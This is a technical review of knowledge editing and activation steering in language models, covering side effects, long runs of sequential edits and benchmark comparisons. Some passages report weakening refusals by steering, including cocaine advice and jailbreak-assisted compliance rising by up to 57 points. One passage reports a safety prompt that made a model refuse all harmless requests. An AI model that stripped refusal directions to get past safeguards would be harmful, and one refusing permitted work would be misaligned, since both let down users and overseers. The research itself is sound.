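Edits often spread to the wrong facts, because they affect any input whose key resembles the edited one, whether or not the two facts are logically related.

Edits can change a model's answers about unrelated subjects, and similar wording makes this more likely. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) made edits with AlphaEdit, then tested prompts about unrelated subjects. Some prompts reused the edit's wording with another name, such as "Tokyo Tower is located in the city of" after the Eiffel Tower edit. Others asked for the same thing in quite different words. The model's top answer changed on 56.6% of the similarly worded prompts and 49.3% of the others. The second figure is more worrying, because the edits should have changed neither group and these prompts didn't share their wording.

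An edit is more likely to damage other facts about the same subject. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, trained small models on invented worlds of 200 entities and 50 relations, so they knew every fact each model had learned. When they edited single facts with ROME, more than 99% of the facts that shared only a relation with the edited fact remained intact. Between 17% and 57% of the other facts about the edited subject did, depending on the model.

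The usual locality tests can miss damage to other facts about the edited subject. CounterFact checks facts about neighbouring subjects, but in Takahashi's experiments ROME hardly affected facts about other subjects. After the Eiffel Tower edit, asking the model about the tower's height or designer would be more likely to reveal damage.

Editing facts about subjects with many connections caused the widest damage. This pattern appeared only in worlds where a few entities had many connections and most had few, which is closer to real knowledge than a world with evenly spread links. Part of the reason may be that a subject with more facts has more that can be damaged. These were tiny models that read two-token questions, so the percentages won't carry over to large ones, but editing a fact about France would probably cause more damage than editing one about a minor French village.

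In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEdit to edit facts in 13 ordinary language models with 1 billion to 123 billion weights. The facts came from different levels of a hierarchy, from broad concepts down to details such as the year of a discovery. Edits to broad concepts were the most likely to change related facts that should have stayed the same.

### What happens as edits accumulate

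In 2024, Jia-Chen Gu and colleagues reported in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* that edits meant to improve factual accuracy often weakened reasoning and question answering. Long sequences of edits were worse. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one at a time and found that the average success rate across six methods dropped to about 9%. Models edited with ROME or MEMIT answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly. FT-M did best, at 40.5%, but it preserved at most about a fifth of the model's answers to unrelated questions. MEMIT did better when all 1,000 facts were written in one batch, as its designers intended, but stayed below 30%.

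Ren and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. A layer's output varies a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. They compare the size of an edit's push along a direction with the usual size of the signal there:

*R* = |*c*| / (*σ* / √*n*)

Here *c* is the change the edit causes along the direction, *σ* is the direction's singular value, which measures its total variation over *n* sample inputs, and *σ*/√*n* is the typical size of the signal. In layer 10 of Llama 3.1, the largest *σ* was about 300 and the smallest about 0.000008. A change too small to notice in the direction with the largest *σ* would be much larger than the normal signal in the direction with the smallest, and repeated edits can add up.

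In long sequences of ROME edits, larger values of *R* correlated with lower success (rank correlation −0.86) and worse locality (−0.91). AlphaEdit showed no significant relationship. The theory also doesn't establish that the weakest directions matter, since later layers might ignore a direction that carries almost no signal. Ren's team present it as a hypothesis that others could disprove.

The best evidence against this pessimism comes from the rescaling editors that Ma and colleagues studied. Subtracting the running average removes the shift that all edits share, which would otherwise build up. The team found that successive updates were then nearly at right angles to each other and stayed about the same size.

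Editors differ greatly over long sequences of edits, and some can avoid collapse even after thousands of changes to a model's weights. After 20,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3, efficacy was 0.1% for MEMIT and 90.1% for UltraEdit. AlphaEdit's efficacy was 86.1% on zsRE but only 6.4% on another dataset. The editors that rescale also largely preserved scores on general language tests through 30,000 edits. StableEdit, the team's own refinement of UltraEdit, still had an efficacy of 72.4% after 500,000 edits.

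However, edits by two of these durable editors, RLEdit and UltraEdit, mostly failed the multiple-choice test. These edits may last partly because they change the model less. In the same experiments by Gu, Huang and colleagues, AlphaEdit shifted the model much more strongly towards the new answers than UltraEdit did, but it also disturbed the probabilities of unrelated answers more than twice as much. Nobody seems to have shown yet that one editor can make deep changes and still work after a very long sequence of edits.

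Edits can also become less reliable when facts change more than once. Gu, Huang and colleagues edited 1,000 facts into a model, replaced them with contradictory ones, and then restored the first set. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the intended answer 79.4% of the time after the first round but only 56.8% after the third.

General tests can also miss damage. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, studied how an edited model responds to a document that conflicts with its memory, using only questions about unedited facts. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, the seven-billion-weight model Qwen2.5 scored 60.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, down only slightly from 62.8%. But its confidence became a much worse guide to whether it had been right to answer from the document or from memory. Random changes to the weights did less harm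 to the reliability of its confidence, even though they cut its MMLU score to 37.3%.

A gentle form of fine-tuning did about as much harm as MEMIT without changing the exam score. Anand treats this as the cleanest case, but the fine-tuned model had also become about three times worse at predicting ordinary text by the usual measure, and random changes with a similar effect on prediction did nearly as much harm. The MEMIT result is better evidence that editing itself caused the harm.

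Three of the five pairings of model and editing method that Anand tried, including AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5, fell to the level of guessing on the exam after 1,000 edits. The measured success of their edits stayed at 100%, so checking only the edited facts would not have revealed the damage. Anand estimated the keys to protect from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have made MEMIT and AlphaEdit look worse.

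### When is it worth editing a fact?

For most factual updates, retrieval is a better choice than weight editing. It did better than every weight-editing method that Ren and colleagues tested, and correcting a stored document repeatedly doesn't damage the model. In the multiple-choice test, an unedited Llama 3 chose the new answer 88.5% of the time when the prompt included a passage supporting it, more often than any edited model did without one.

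The main drawback of retrieval is that the system has to search for and read documents every time someone asks a question, whereas an edited model runs as fast as before. Edits are now quick to make too. Ma and colleagues measured 0.07 seconds per edit for UltraEdit and about six seconds for AlphaEdit. Editing therefore makes most sense for a small number of stable facts, ideally about subjects with few connections, in a model that has to run quickly or without a document store. It is also useful in research, where the aim may be to learn how a model responds to a controlled change.

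Fine-tuning is not clearly worse than editing for a single fact. In Yang's realistic test, the fine-tuning method FT-M slightly beat the editing method ROME on Llama 2 but lost to it on Llama 3, 56.0% to 69.1%. Fine-tuning can do serious damage over many updates, and Luo and colleagues found that LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, was unstable and prone to drift.

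Heavy editing can make retrieval work less well, so using both is not necessarily the safest option. Anand gave Qwen2.5 a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one for each question, which is a harsher test than most real searches. The model answered 59.2% of the questions correctly before editing and 45.4% after 1,000 MEMIT edits to other facts.

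## How can a behaviour be turned up or down from inside?

To change a behaviour such as politeness or a habit of refusing requests, researchers usually look for a direction in the model's hidden states that is associated with it. They can then add or remove that direction while the model runs, or make the removal permanent by editing the weights. ROME and similar methods are not suited to such behaviours because they look up a fact by its subject, and these behaviours have no subject and can affect any sentence the model writes.

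### Finding a direction from examples

The simplest way to find a direction is to compare two sets of prompts. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, use 400 general statements, such as "Money can't buy happiness", and ask a model what it thinks of them. Half of the prompts begin with an extra instruction, for instance to speak as someone who is afraid of marriage. A program records a hidden state from each prompt at every layer, and the direction at that layer is the difference between the two averages:

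*v* = (average hidden state with the instruction) − (average hidden state without it)

Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out, which leaves roughly what the instruction changed. If the averages were (4, 2) and (1, −2), the difference would be (3, 4). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, *u* = (0.6, 0.8).

Another option is to train a probe, a small classifier that uses only the hidden states to tell the two sets apart. A linear probe computes a score *w*·*h* + *b*, and the learned list of numbers *w* can serve as the direction.

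Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, use a more flexible probe called a Recursive Feature Machine. It predicts whether a concept is present by comparing a hidden state with labelled examples. It then calculates the gradient *g* of that prediction for each of the *n* examples, which shows which changes to the hidden state would alter the prediction most, and combines them into a matrix:

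*M* = (*g*₁*g*₁ᵀ + … + *g*ₙ*g*ₙᵀ) / *n*

The probe uses *M* to update its measure of which examples are similar, and repeats the process several times. The eigenvector that *M* stretches most becomes the direction for the concept. As few as 64 labelled prompts can be enough.

Pushing a model's hidden states along a direction that reveals a behaviour may not cause that behaviour. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) kept the steering procedure fixed and changed only the text and tokens that supplied the hidden states. It tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on tasks such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry or refusing to answer. A steered answer counted as a success only if it showed the intended behaviour and was readable.

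Reading the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, just before the answer began, gave a success rate of 47.6%. Averaging over finished answers that already showed the behaviour gave only 19.8%. Both figures use the best layers and strengths found in a search, so a less carefully tuned setup would probably do worse.

Ye and colleagues conclude that a useful direction captures what the model is about to do. To find a direction about dogs, for example, they cut a sentence off at "Before bed, I like to settle down with my" and read the hidden state there. Prompts of this kind, combined with an instruction and some examples, worked best in all three models. But averaging over both an instruction and its answer reached 42.6% in the first comparison, so finished answers can also be useful.

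### Sparse autoencoders

Both methods require someone to name the behaviour first. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for many directions at once, without labels. It is a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large collection of features, using only a few of them at a time:

*f* = ReLU(*Eh* + *b*), and *h* ≈ *Df* + *c*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list *f* gives the strength of each feature, and each column of the matrix *D* is one feature's direction. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to rebuild *h* accurately, with a penalty for using many features. This is meant to separate concepts that a network has packed together in superposition. A person or another language model then works out what each feature represents by looking at the inputs that activate it.

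In May 2024 Anthropic reported that it had extracted millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. According to New Atlas's *World-first research dissects an AI's mind, and starts editing its thoughts*, one feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. Features with similar directions responded to Alcatraz and the 1906 San Francisco earthquake.

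An editor can hold feature *i* at a chosen strength *s* by replacing *h* with *h* + (*s* − *f*ᵢ)*d*ᵢ, where *d*ᵢ is the feature's direction. When Anthropic turned up the bridge feature, Claude brought the bridge into its answers to all sorts of questions. Anthropic let the public try this version, called Golden Gate Claude, for 24 hours. A developer who publishes as dlouapre later tried to make an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, bring up the Eiffel Tower in the same way, and found it harder than expected.

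The disadvantage is that the editor has to find the right feature among millions. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, who worked on the Recursive Feature Machine, compares this to fishing with a big net for one species of fish. Probes need labelled examples, but they let the editor target a chosen concept directly.

### Adding and removing

Steering turns a behaviour up by adding a multiple of its direction *v* to the model's activations *h*, giving *h*′ = *h* + *av*. A negative *a* turns the behaviour down. Researchers often do this at many layers, with a separate direction for each. They can also add several directions together, as Beaglehole and colleagues did to get dishonest answers in Shakespearean English.

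Removing a direction subtracts only as much of it as the hidden state contains. For a direction *u* of length one,

*h*′ = *h* − (*u*·*h*)*u*

The dot product *u*·*h* multiplies the matching numbers in *u* and *h* and adds the results, which measures how far the hidden state *h* extends along the direction *u*. Removing the direction sets this value to zero. If the value is already zero, removal changes nothing, whereas subtracting a fixed amount would push the hidden state the opposite way.

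Take *h* = (3, 1) and *u* = (0.6, 0.8). The reading along *u* is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, so removal subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08) and leaves

*h*′ = (1.44, −1.08).

Suppose the model reads a second concept along (1, 0). Removing the first concept unintentionally lowers this reading from 3 to 1.44. The two directions overlap, with a dot product of 0.6, so removing 2.6 units of the first concept also removes 2.6 × 0.6 = 1.56 units of the second. Adding the first concept has the same problem. With *a* = 2, the hidden state becomes (4.2, 2.6), and the second concept rises from 3 to 4.2.

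An editor could avoid this side effect by subtracting a different vector. Subtracting 2.6 × (0, 1.25) gives (3, −2.25), which also has a reading of zero along *u* but leaves the second concept at 3. However, this change is larger (3.25 instead of 2.6) and affects only the second number, which may matter for something else. A method called LEACE uses statistics about ordinary hidden states to choose a vector that removes the concept with as little overall distortion as possible.

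Editors can also remove only part of a direction, or use several directions together. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how models handle different languages, puts a set of language directions in the columns of a matrix *U* and uses

*h*′ = *h* − λ*UU*ᵀ*h*.

In its reference setup, λ is 0.3 in the middle layers, which weakens the language signal by 30%, and −0.3 in the upper layers, which strengthens it by 30%. The idea is that differences between languages may interfere with reasoning in the middle layers, but the model needs them in the upper layers to answer in the right language.

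Choosing the strength is mostly trial and error. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tested 150 concepts on 50 prompts in three small models and found that the workable range of *a* varied with the concept, the prompt, the method and the model. With directions from probes, one Llama model needed less than a twentieth of the strength that the other two models needed. Surface habits such as using emojis or a certain style of punctuation were harder to steer than more abstract concepts, perhaps because a single direction captures them less well.

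### Making the change permanent

Steering requires extra code that runs every time someone uses the model. An editor can avoid this by writing the removal into a matrix *W* whose output goes into the hidden state:

*W*′ = *W* − *a* *uu*ᵀ*W*

For any input *x*, the new output is *Wx* − *a*(*u*·*Wx*)*u*. Setting *a* = 1 applies the removal formula to *Wx*, so the matrix can no longer add anything along *u*. Setting *a* = 0.5 halves what the matrix adds along *u*, and a negative value strengthens the behaviour.

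In the example, let *W* be the identity matrix and *a* = 1. Then

*W*′ = [[0.64, −0.48], [−0.48, 0.36]],

which turns (3, 1) into (1.44, −1.08), as steering did. This is the matrix *P* from the AlphaEdit example. There it acted on the input side of an update, whereas here it acts on the output side, so that no input can make the layer write along *u*.

Editing one matrix doesn't remove the direction *u* from the whole model, because other layers can still write along it. An editor has to change every matrix that writes to the hidden state, in both the attention and MLP layers, as well as the table that gives each token its first numbers. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, ProFS, which edits a model's weights away from a set of toxic directions.

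Task arithmetic also makes a lasting change, but it works with whole sets of weights and needs no direction in the hidden states. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced it in 2022. An editor fine-tunes a copy of a model on some task and subtracts the original weights from the new ones. Adding this difference to the original model gives it the new skill, and subtracting it makes the model worse at the task. For example, if fine-tuning on rude text moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.58, the difference is 0.08, and subtracting it from the original gives 0.42. Editors can scale these differences and combine them across tasks if all the copies started from the same model. The method still requires training, and the difference contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including changes unrelated to the target behaviour.

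### Steering 512 concepts

The largest test of whether concepts have usable directions appeared in *Science* in February 2026. Beaglehole and colleagues used Recursive Feature Machines to extract 512 concepts of five kinds. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* gives examples of each: fears (of marriage or buttons), experts (a medievalist), moods (boastful), fondness for places (Boston) and personas (Ada Lovelace). To find the direction for "conspiracy theorist", they trained the probe to distinguish 100 prompts about conspiracies from 100 others. When they turned that concept up and asked the model about a famous photograph of the Earth from Apollo 17, it answered as a conspiracy theorist would.

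UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* describes steering models that included large open ones from the Llama and DeepSeek families. Steering also worked in Chinese and Hindi. Finding a direction and steering with it took less than a minute on one graphics processor and used fewer than 500 training examples. Steering improved performance on some narrow tasks, such as translating Python code to C++, but turning down refusal also made a model give advice on using cocaine.

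The team used the same directions to detect concepts, including hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. In the 2025 preprint, a detector built on the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 was right 93.8% of the time on one hallucination benchmark, compared with 65.2% for GPT-4o, a much stronger model at the time. The detector had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples from that benchmark, while GPT-4o only received instructions.

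In the *Science* study, newer and larger models were easier to steer. This is encouraging for steering the most capable systems, but the researchers could not test closed models such as Claude, because steering requires access to the hidden states. How steerable a model looks also depends heavily on how researchers find the directions.

Davarmanesh and colleagues showed this with the same 512 concepts. They could steer Llama 3.1 8B towards only 49.3% of them with the earlier study's token, which closes the label that marks the assistant's turn. When they used the token that opens the label instead, success on fears rose from about 10% to 74.5%, but success on moods fell from 99.0% to 72.5%.

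They then automatically selected the token at each layer that attended most to the added instruction, which raised overall success to 78.2%. They also weighted each example by the attention to the instruction, because telling a model to act afraid of snakes changes its answer to "What is your greatest fear?" much more than its answer to "What color is the sky?" With this change, they could steer the model towards about 95% of the concepts. Many of the earlier failures therefore came from poor directions, and part of the apparent advantage of larger models could be that a crude method finds good directions in them more easily.

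Large models may also resist steering in ways that small ones rarely do. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, researchers steered models towards topics that conflicted with the user's request. The largest, Llama 3.3 70B, sometimes stopped partway through its answer, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the original task while the steering was still active.

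A model will express most of the 512 concepts if asked, and the steering directions themselves come from prompts that ask for the behaviour. Steering a model to sound boastful therefore has little practical advantage over telling it to boast. Steering is more useful where instructions fail, as with a model trained to refuse certain requests, or where an editor wants finer control over how strong the behaviour is.

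### Changing one part of a sentence

Adding a direction for "clever" might make a whole answer about cleverness, but it can't specify who is clever. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) introduces a method called DISCOVER that makes this kind of edit possible. It assumes that a model stores each item, or filler, together with its role, such as the subject of a sentence or the second number in a sum. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the general formula:

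*h* = *f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …

Each *f* is the list of numbers for a filler, and each *r* is the list for its role. ⊗ means multiplying the two lists into a grid, as ROME's update does with a column and a row.

For example, let "spy" be (1, 0) and "poet" be (0, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). "The spy helped the poet" then gives [[1, 0], [0, 1]], and "The poet helped the spy" gives [[0, 1], [1, 0]]. If the model only added up the words, both sentences would give (1, 1), which doesn't show who helped whom. Multiplying the grid by the subject role gives the subject, which is (1, 0), or "spy", for the first sentence. Adding (*f*′ − *f*) ⊗ *r* replaces a filler *f* with *f*′ in a role *r* and leaves the other roles unchanged.

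DISCOVER learns a formula of this kind from many examples of a model's internal representations. The researchers then replaced the real representations with the formula's output and checked whether the model still worked. They tested seven large models this way, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Нейросети сами научились определять роли членов предложения для «понимания» текста*. They studied GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, in most detail. The largest change in its accuracy was 2.36%, in arithmetic.

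They also edited the contents. They gave GPT-OSS the calculation −2 + 3 × −4, which equals −14. When the researchers replaced the internal representation of 3 with that of 8, the model answered −34, the correct result for −2 + 8 × −4. In another edit, they moved "clever" from the poet to the spy, and the model responded as if it had read about a clever spy. Techno-Science reports that the researchers tested 31 types of edit across arithmetic, logic, computer code and language, and that answers changed as predicted in 90.3% of cases on average.

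This is better evidence about how a model represents something than a steered change of tone, because each edit should produce a specific new answer, and a general disturbance would rarely produce −34. The researchers also trained DISCOVER without some combinations of filler and role. The formula still handled most of them well, which suggests that the model combines fillers and roles systematically instead of storing each pair separately. This evidence is weakest for arithmetic in GPT-OSS, the source of the −34 example, where the formula did not do substantially better than the baseline on many unseen pairs.

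The exercises were all well-defined tasks in which a researcher could list the roles in advance. It's much less clear what the roles would be in an open conversation, or for a trait such as honesty. For now, DISCOVER allows precise edits to structured content, but changing a behaviour that affects a whole answer still requires broader directions.

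## What else changes when a model is steered?

Steering a model almost always changes more than the targeted behaviour. Because directions overlap, the model may also write less fluently, stray from the question or change which requests it refuses. These side effects usually grow with steering strength. In the broadest comparison covered here, any steering method that had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt also did more damage.

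### Effect and damage rise together

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* They built a set of tests called SteerScope and ran it on 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, in two versions of Google's Gemma 2 with about 2 billion and 9 billion weights. Each method had to make the model bring up a given concept, and nearly every method was tested on 500 concepts.

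SteerScope has 15 measures. To measure the intended effect, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept. Eleven cover side effects, including changes in fluency, relevance to the question, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The last three measure whether the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the number and choice of training examples.

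The team combines the eleven side effects into one number:

*D* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*₁₁) / 11

Each *d* is the loss on one measure as a share of that measure's range. For example, if fluency falls from 1.8 to 1.4 on its scale of 0 to 2, its *d* is 0.2. A *D* of 0.10 means the model lost a tenth of the range on average.

When the team increased the strength of a method, the intended effect and *D* generally rose together. Geometry explains part of this dose problem, because adding a direction twice as strongly also moves the reading for every overlapping concept twice as far. At high enough strengths, the model's text becomes incoherent.

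Very weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests. In the smaller model, steering with some concepts slightly raised accuracy on the MMLU exam, but steering in the opposite direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. The gain therefore probably came from a connection between the concept and the exam questions rather than from a general benefit of small disturbances.

### Steering against prompting

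The table gives results for the larger model on English questions, with each method at the strength that scored best overall. All figures are changes in points on scales of 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| One fixed prompt for all concepts | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
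| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Difference of averages | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

A-PSR, the strongest steering method, learns to imitate the effect of a prompt at every layer and varies the steering strength from token to token. It made the model express concepts more clearly than the tailored prompts did, but it also did more damage. Directions taken directly from averages or from a sparse autoencoder did much worse, probably because they are built without checking what the steered model will write.

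A single score such as *D* depends on how much weight each side effect gets, so Yang and colleagues recalculated it with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of them, no method at any strength beat the tailored prompt on both effect and damage. When the weights were concentrated on a few measures, that share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. Someone who cares about only one or two kinds of damage might therefore find a steering method that does better than the prompt.

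In the smaller model, steering also made answers less relevant in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish than in English, though its intended effect was usually about as strong. With the difference of averages, the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 points in English to 0.61 in the other languages. With tailored prompts it rose less, from 0.11 to 0.20.

All this is good evidence against steering a model towards something it would readily do if asked, but much weaker evidence about cases where instructions fail. Both models were also small, and most of the steering methods acted at only one layer.

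An earlier benchmark, *AxBench* (2025), found that simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders, but it measured side effects only on relevance and fluency. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this finding in *Steering LLMs?*. Their sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA fine-tuning on the same benchmark when they used a supervised procedure to choose and label features, so some of the poor results for sparse autoencoders came from picking the wrong features.

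Prompting has side effects too. Si and colleagues compared prompting, steering and changes to how a model picks its next word, in four models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. One safety prompt asks the model to judge whether a request is safe before answering. This prompt raised the smallest Mistral model's refusal rate on a set of harmless requests from 9% to 100%, and lowered its MMLU accuracy from 55.6% to 26.1%.

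Steering did a different kind of damage in the same model. A direction meant to make the model more truthful cut its score for open-ended answers from 8.2 to 1.7 out of 10, while its MMLU accuracy stayed at 55.6%. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the problem. The comparison put steering at a bit of a disadvantage, because the team took the layer and strength from earlier work, and these settings often don't suit a new model. The team also tried eight combinations of methods on Llama 2, and none improved safety, truthfulness and bias together.

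### Sixty-seven behaviours

SteerScope measures whether a model gets worse, but steering can also change a model's manner in ways that are neither clearly better nor worse. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) maps these changes for 67 behaviours, such as showing empathy, asking for clarification, citing sources and refusing borderline requests.

The team tested Gemma 3 with 4 billion and 12 billion weights, and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. For each of 67 behaviours, they computed a direction from a difference of averages and checked that it changed the intended behaviour. Between 47 and 52 directions passed in each model. The team then steered with each of these at five strengths on up to 96 prompts, from coding problems to angry customer complaints. This produced about 128,000 answers per model, and another language model scored every answer for all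 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale of 1 to 4.

For each prompt they fitted a straight line to the scores for behaviour *j* at different strengths of steering for behaviour *i*. The average slope is *M*ᵢⱼ, and the side effect is

Δᵢⱼ = *w*ᵢ × *M*ᵢⱼ,

where *w*ᵢ is the width of the range of strengths used. A straight line fitted most of the data well, so within this range side effects grow roughly in proportion to the dose.

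Steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33% to 50% of the pairs, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. In the smallest model, the largest change was 1.09 points, which occurred when steering the model to explain its policies more clearly also made it offer more unrequested suggestions. In a small control experiment, steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at several times the usual strength.

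Many directions make the model either elaborate more, with examples and extra suggestions, or answer more tersely. This pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in the whole table of effects. But about half of the significant side effects remained largely intact after the team removed it, so checking the length of answers would not be enough.

Side effects between two behaviours also often differ depending on which one is steered. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs in which steering each behaviour significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

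This limits how well cosine similarity, a common shortcut, can predict whether two directions will have similar effects. The cosine between A and B is the same as between B and A, so it can't predict a positive effect one way and a negative effect the other. In tests by Ong and colleagues, plain cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refined versions explained 23%. Even 23% is generous, since the team could only tell which version was best after measuring the effects.

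The scores are the weakest part of the study. A second language model's scores closely matched the first's (rank correlation 0.93). But when one author rated 15 of the behaviours without seeing the scores, agreement reached the team's threshold for only four. Language models may interpret "initiative" similarly to one another but differently from most people.

### Forecasting a side effect

Measuring 128,000 answers for every model is expensive, so Ong's team also tried to predict side effects without steering at all. Their method needs only one to two thousand ordinary answers per model:

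1. For each behaviour *j*, train a linear probe *r*ⱼ to predict the behaviour's score from the hidden states at a later layer.
2. Fit a matrix *W* that predicts the hidden state at that later layer from the hidden state at the layer where steering will happen.
3. For a steering direction *v*ᵢ, calculate the predicted effect on behaviour *j* as *r*ⱼ · (*Wv*ᵢ).

*W* estimates how several more layers will change the push, and the probe estimates how much of behaviour *j* the result contains.

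The method uses a direction *v* for the steered behaviour and a probe *r* for the other one, so its predictions can differ depending on which behaviour is steered. Suppose behaviour A has *v* = (1, 0) and *r* = (1, −1), behaviour B has *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *r* = (1, 1), and *W* is the identity matrix. The predicted effect of steering A on B is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1, while the predicted effect of steering B on A is 1 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = −0.2. The cosine of the two directions is 0.6 whichever behaviour is steered.

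The team tested the method's forecasts on behaviours whose side effects had been held out from it. They scored the forecasts only on behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. Among the tenth of effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

However, plain cosine similarity got the sign right on 66% to 75% of the effects it predicted would be largest, and the difference between the methods could be due to chance. The new method has a clearer advantage in ranking side effects from most positive to most negative. For a newly steered behaviour, its rankings had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured ones, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Because the measurements are noisy, even a perfect forecast would score only about 0.83 to 0.91.

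The method is also worse at predicting how large an effect will be. The 10% of effects that it flagged most strongly included only 18% to 23% of the largest real ones. Size depends more on which behaviour is measured, which explained 34% to 49% of the variation, than on which behaviour is steered, which explained 5% to 15%. A list of behaviours that shift easily would therefore be a better guide to the biggest changes, but making one requires steering the model many times. The forecasts can help researchers decide what to test first, but they are too incomplete to show that a direction is safe.

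### Refusals that weaken by accident

Steering a model to be more open or agreeable may also change which harmful requests it refuses. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested this in six models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights, using directions for traits and opinions with no obvious connection to refusal.

Steering for these traits changed how often the models complied with harmful requests. On plainly worded requests, the change was usually under 15 percentage points. When the requests also used a simple known trick for getting around refusals, steering raised compliance by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait. In the Qwen family, larger models tended to change more. One direction that weakened refusals also led to fewer mistaken refusals of harmless requests, while one that strengthened refusals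 led to more.

Li's team attribute this to overlap between the steering direction and the model's refusal direction, which they find by comparing hidden states for harmful and harmless requests. Steering weakens refusals if its direction points partly against the refusal direction, and strengthens them if it points partly along it. With one of the two tricks, the cosine between the two directions explained 85% to 91% of the variation in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest.

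To test whether the overlap causes the change, Li and colleagues removed the refusal direction from each steering direction before using it. The average effect on refusals shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. It would have nearly disappeared if the overlap were the whole explanation. They suggest that refusal uses several directions, or that later layers recreate the part they removed. Either way, the overlap seems to be a real but fairly small cause, despite the strong correlation.

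Ong's results fit this explanation less well. Across about 50 directions per model, they found no positive link between a direction's cosine with the refusal direction and its effect on refusals (correlations of −0.10 to −0.02). Both teams tested a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, so a difference between models can't fully explain the disagreement. But Li's team used far fewer traits and tried to bypass the model's refusals, whereas Ong's team scored how strictly models handled borderline requests. A pattern that holds for a few traits under attack may not hold for a wide range of behaviours in ordinary use. For now, a low cosine with the refusal direction is poor evidence that steering will leave refusals unchanged, and testing refusals directly is safer.

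### Does more careful steering help?

Many of these experiments arguably use crude directions and steer too strongly. A careful developer could reduce the side effects somewhat by applying a weaker intervention, using it only when a request calls for it, or designing it to protect other behaviours.

Weaker steering reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. Ong's team limited their steering strengths to a range in which the text still read normally, although three directions later turned out to be too strong. They still found dozens of side effects per behaviour.

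*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested steering on four models and seven behaviours. For each behaviour, Raj chose the steering strength with the largest effect that kept losses on three tests of knowledge and reasoning within a set limit, then checked the choice on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings still worked and stayed within the limit. The share rose to 72.7% with a three-point limit and 76.8% with a five-point limit.

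Some failures at the strictest limit may be noise, since one percentage point is only about 12 to 15 questions on these tests and Raj required a margin for error. The intended effects carried over well to new questions of the same kind, but less evenly to free writing. Settings that passed could still damage abilities that the three tests don't measure.

Conditional steering intervenes only when the input seems relevant. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a version where a classifier checks whether a request concerns shutting the model down. If it does, the system tries up to five steering strengths and uses the smallest one that changes the answer enough. An accurate classifier should prevent most damage to answers to unrelated requests, but it can't prevent side effects in the answers the system steers.

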